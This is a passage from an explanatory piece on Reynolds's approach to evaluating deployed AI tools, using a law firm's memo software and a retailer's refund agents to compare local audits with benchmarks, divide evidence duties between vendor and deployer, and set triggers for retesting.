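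A combined average would have misled the firm. Under ordinary conditions, 19 of the 400 checked memos (nearly 5%) were defective, and that rate would have counted against the software for both kinds of request. The lawyers' checks made far more difference to memos about dismissal clauses than to those about notice periods, although the first drafts were similar in quality.

After the claim fails, the firm may fall back only on a narrower use that it named beforehand, such as having the software suggest searches for notice-period questions. It may not redefine the claim to cover just the requests that happened to go well. Reynolds admits that advance rules limit such redefinition but don't prevent it entirely.

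The rule also makes it hard for good software to pass. With 200 requests, it allows only one defective memo. If the true defect rate were 1%, well within the firm's limit, the software would meet the numerical standard only about 40% of the time. With about 305 requests, the rule would allow four defects, and the same software would pass about 80% of the time. A firm that can test only 200 requests should expect many unresolved verdicts and decide beforehand what it will do about them.

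### When local evidence replaces distant evidence

The law firm's study doesn't show whether the software's benchmark score predicted its performance. The score is the same for all 400 requests, so it can't explain why only some memos were defective. To find out, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the local results answer the firm's question without the benchmark.

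The five refund pilots show how soon this can happen. Before B tests anything, and without figures on disputed claims, a prediction of B's success rate from the pilots has a standard error of 7.7 points. An audit of 20 of B's own claims has a standard error of about 7.8 points, so it is about as informative as all five pilots. After B has audited 400 claims, the pilots should get only about 5% of the weight in a combined estimate.

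The distant evidence is still useful for other questions. Checking 20 claims, or even 400, will probably not reveal a mistake that occurs once in 5,000, but a vendor with records from many retailers may have seen it several times. An audit in March can't show how the agent handles the Christmas rush. Benchmarks and other retailers' pilots also help B choose which agents to test.

Local testing often costs less than choosing the wrong agent. Suppose an auditor costs $40 an hour and takes ten minutes per claim. Auditing 400 claims would then cost about $2,700. If B handles 10,000 claims a year and loses $50 on each wrong decision, choosing an agent with an error rate 8 percentage points higher would cost an extra $40,000 a year.

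A study is expensive mainly when it has to support a broad conclusion. A retailer that can't afford a full study can still audit some closed claims, run the agent alongside staff for a few weeks without acting on the agent's decisions, and keep a log of incidents. Reynolds would accept this evidence for a narrower use, with rare failures and untested conditions listed as unresolved.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

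Neither the vendor nor B can gather all this evidence alone. The vendor knows which model and instructions it tested, what material it used for tuning, and which failures it has seen. B knows which claims it receives, how its reviewers work, and what happens to customers afterwards. Reynolds therefore makes each side responsible for the evidence that only it can collect. The vendor is also responsible for what it advertises, and B for how it uses the agent.

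B needs the vendor's results for individual test cases, and the vendor needs B to report failures that the vendor's tests didn't cover. If the raw records are too sensitive to publish, the vendor can release more detailed summaries or let an independent auditor examine the records.

Reynolds recommends naming who can check each assumption. If neither B nor the vendor can find out whether wrongly refused customers stop shopping at B, neither should claim that the agent keeps customers loyal. Vendors have little incentive to volunteer unflattering details, so a buyer probably has the best chance of getting them before it signs the contract.

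### Deciding when to test again

A forecast for B applies to a particular agent, policy and period. Reynolds suggests listing in advance the events that would call it into question, such as a new model, revised instructions, a new kind of case, a change in how staff review decisions, or a serious incident. B doesn't have to start again each time, because an event affects only part of the evidence:

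| What changes | What B has to repeat | What B can keep |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Running the agent on the audited claims | The claims and the auditors' answers |
| B rewrites its refund policy | Working out the right answers, then running the agent | The claims |
| New staff review the agent's decisions | The audit of final decisions | The record of the agent's own decisions |
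| The share of disputed claims rises or falls | The count of claims by type | The success rate for each type |
| Customers start a new kind of fraud | An audit of recent claims | Results for unaffected types of claim |

A trigger is easier to act on if it includes a number. If B chose the challenger for its success on disputed claims, B could agree to review the choice if those claims fall below 40% of all claims in any month, before they reach the one-third share at which A's agent performs as well as the challenger.

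A retest should also report the risks that remain, as well as what has changed. Reynolds imagines 100 tasks, ten of which carry a high risk of failure both before and after an update. Every measure of change is zero, so if B checked only whether the new version was worse than the old one, it could keep approving updates that make the same serious mistake.

All of this requires B to know when the agent has changed. B can ask the vendor to keep the tested version available and to give notice of updates, so that B has time to replay recent conversations through the new version before it reaches customers. If the vendor won't agree, Reynolds recommends limiting what the agent may do. Some models may change so often that B can't finish testing one version before the next replaces it, and the planned use may then not be practical.
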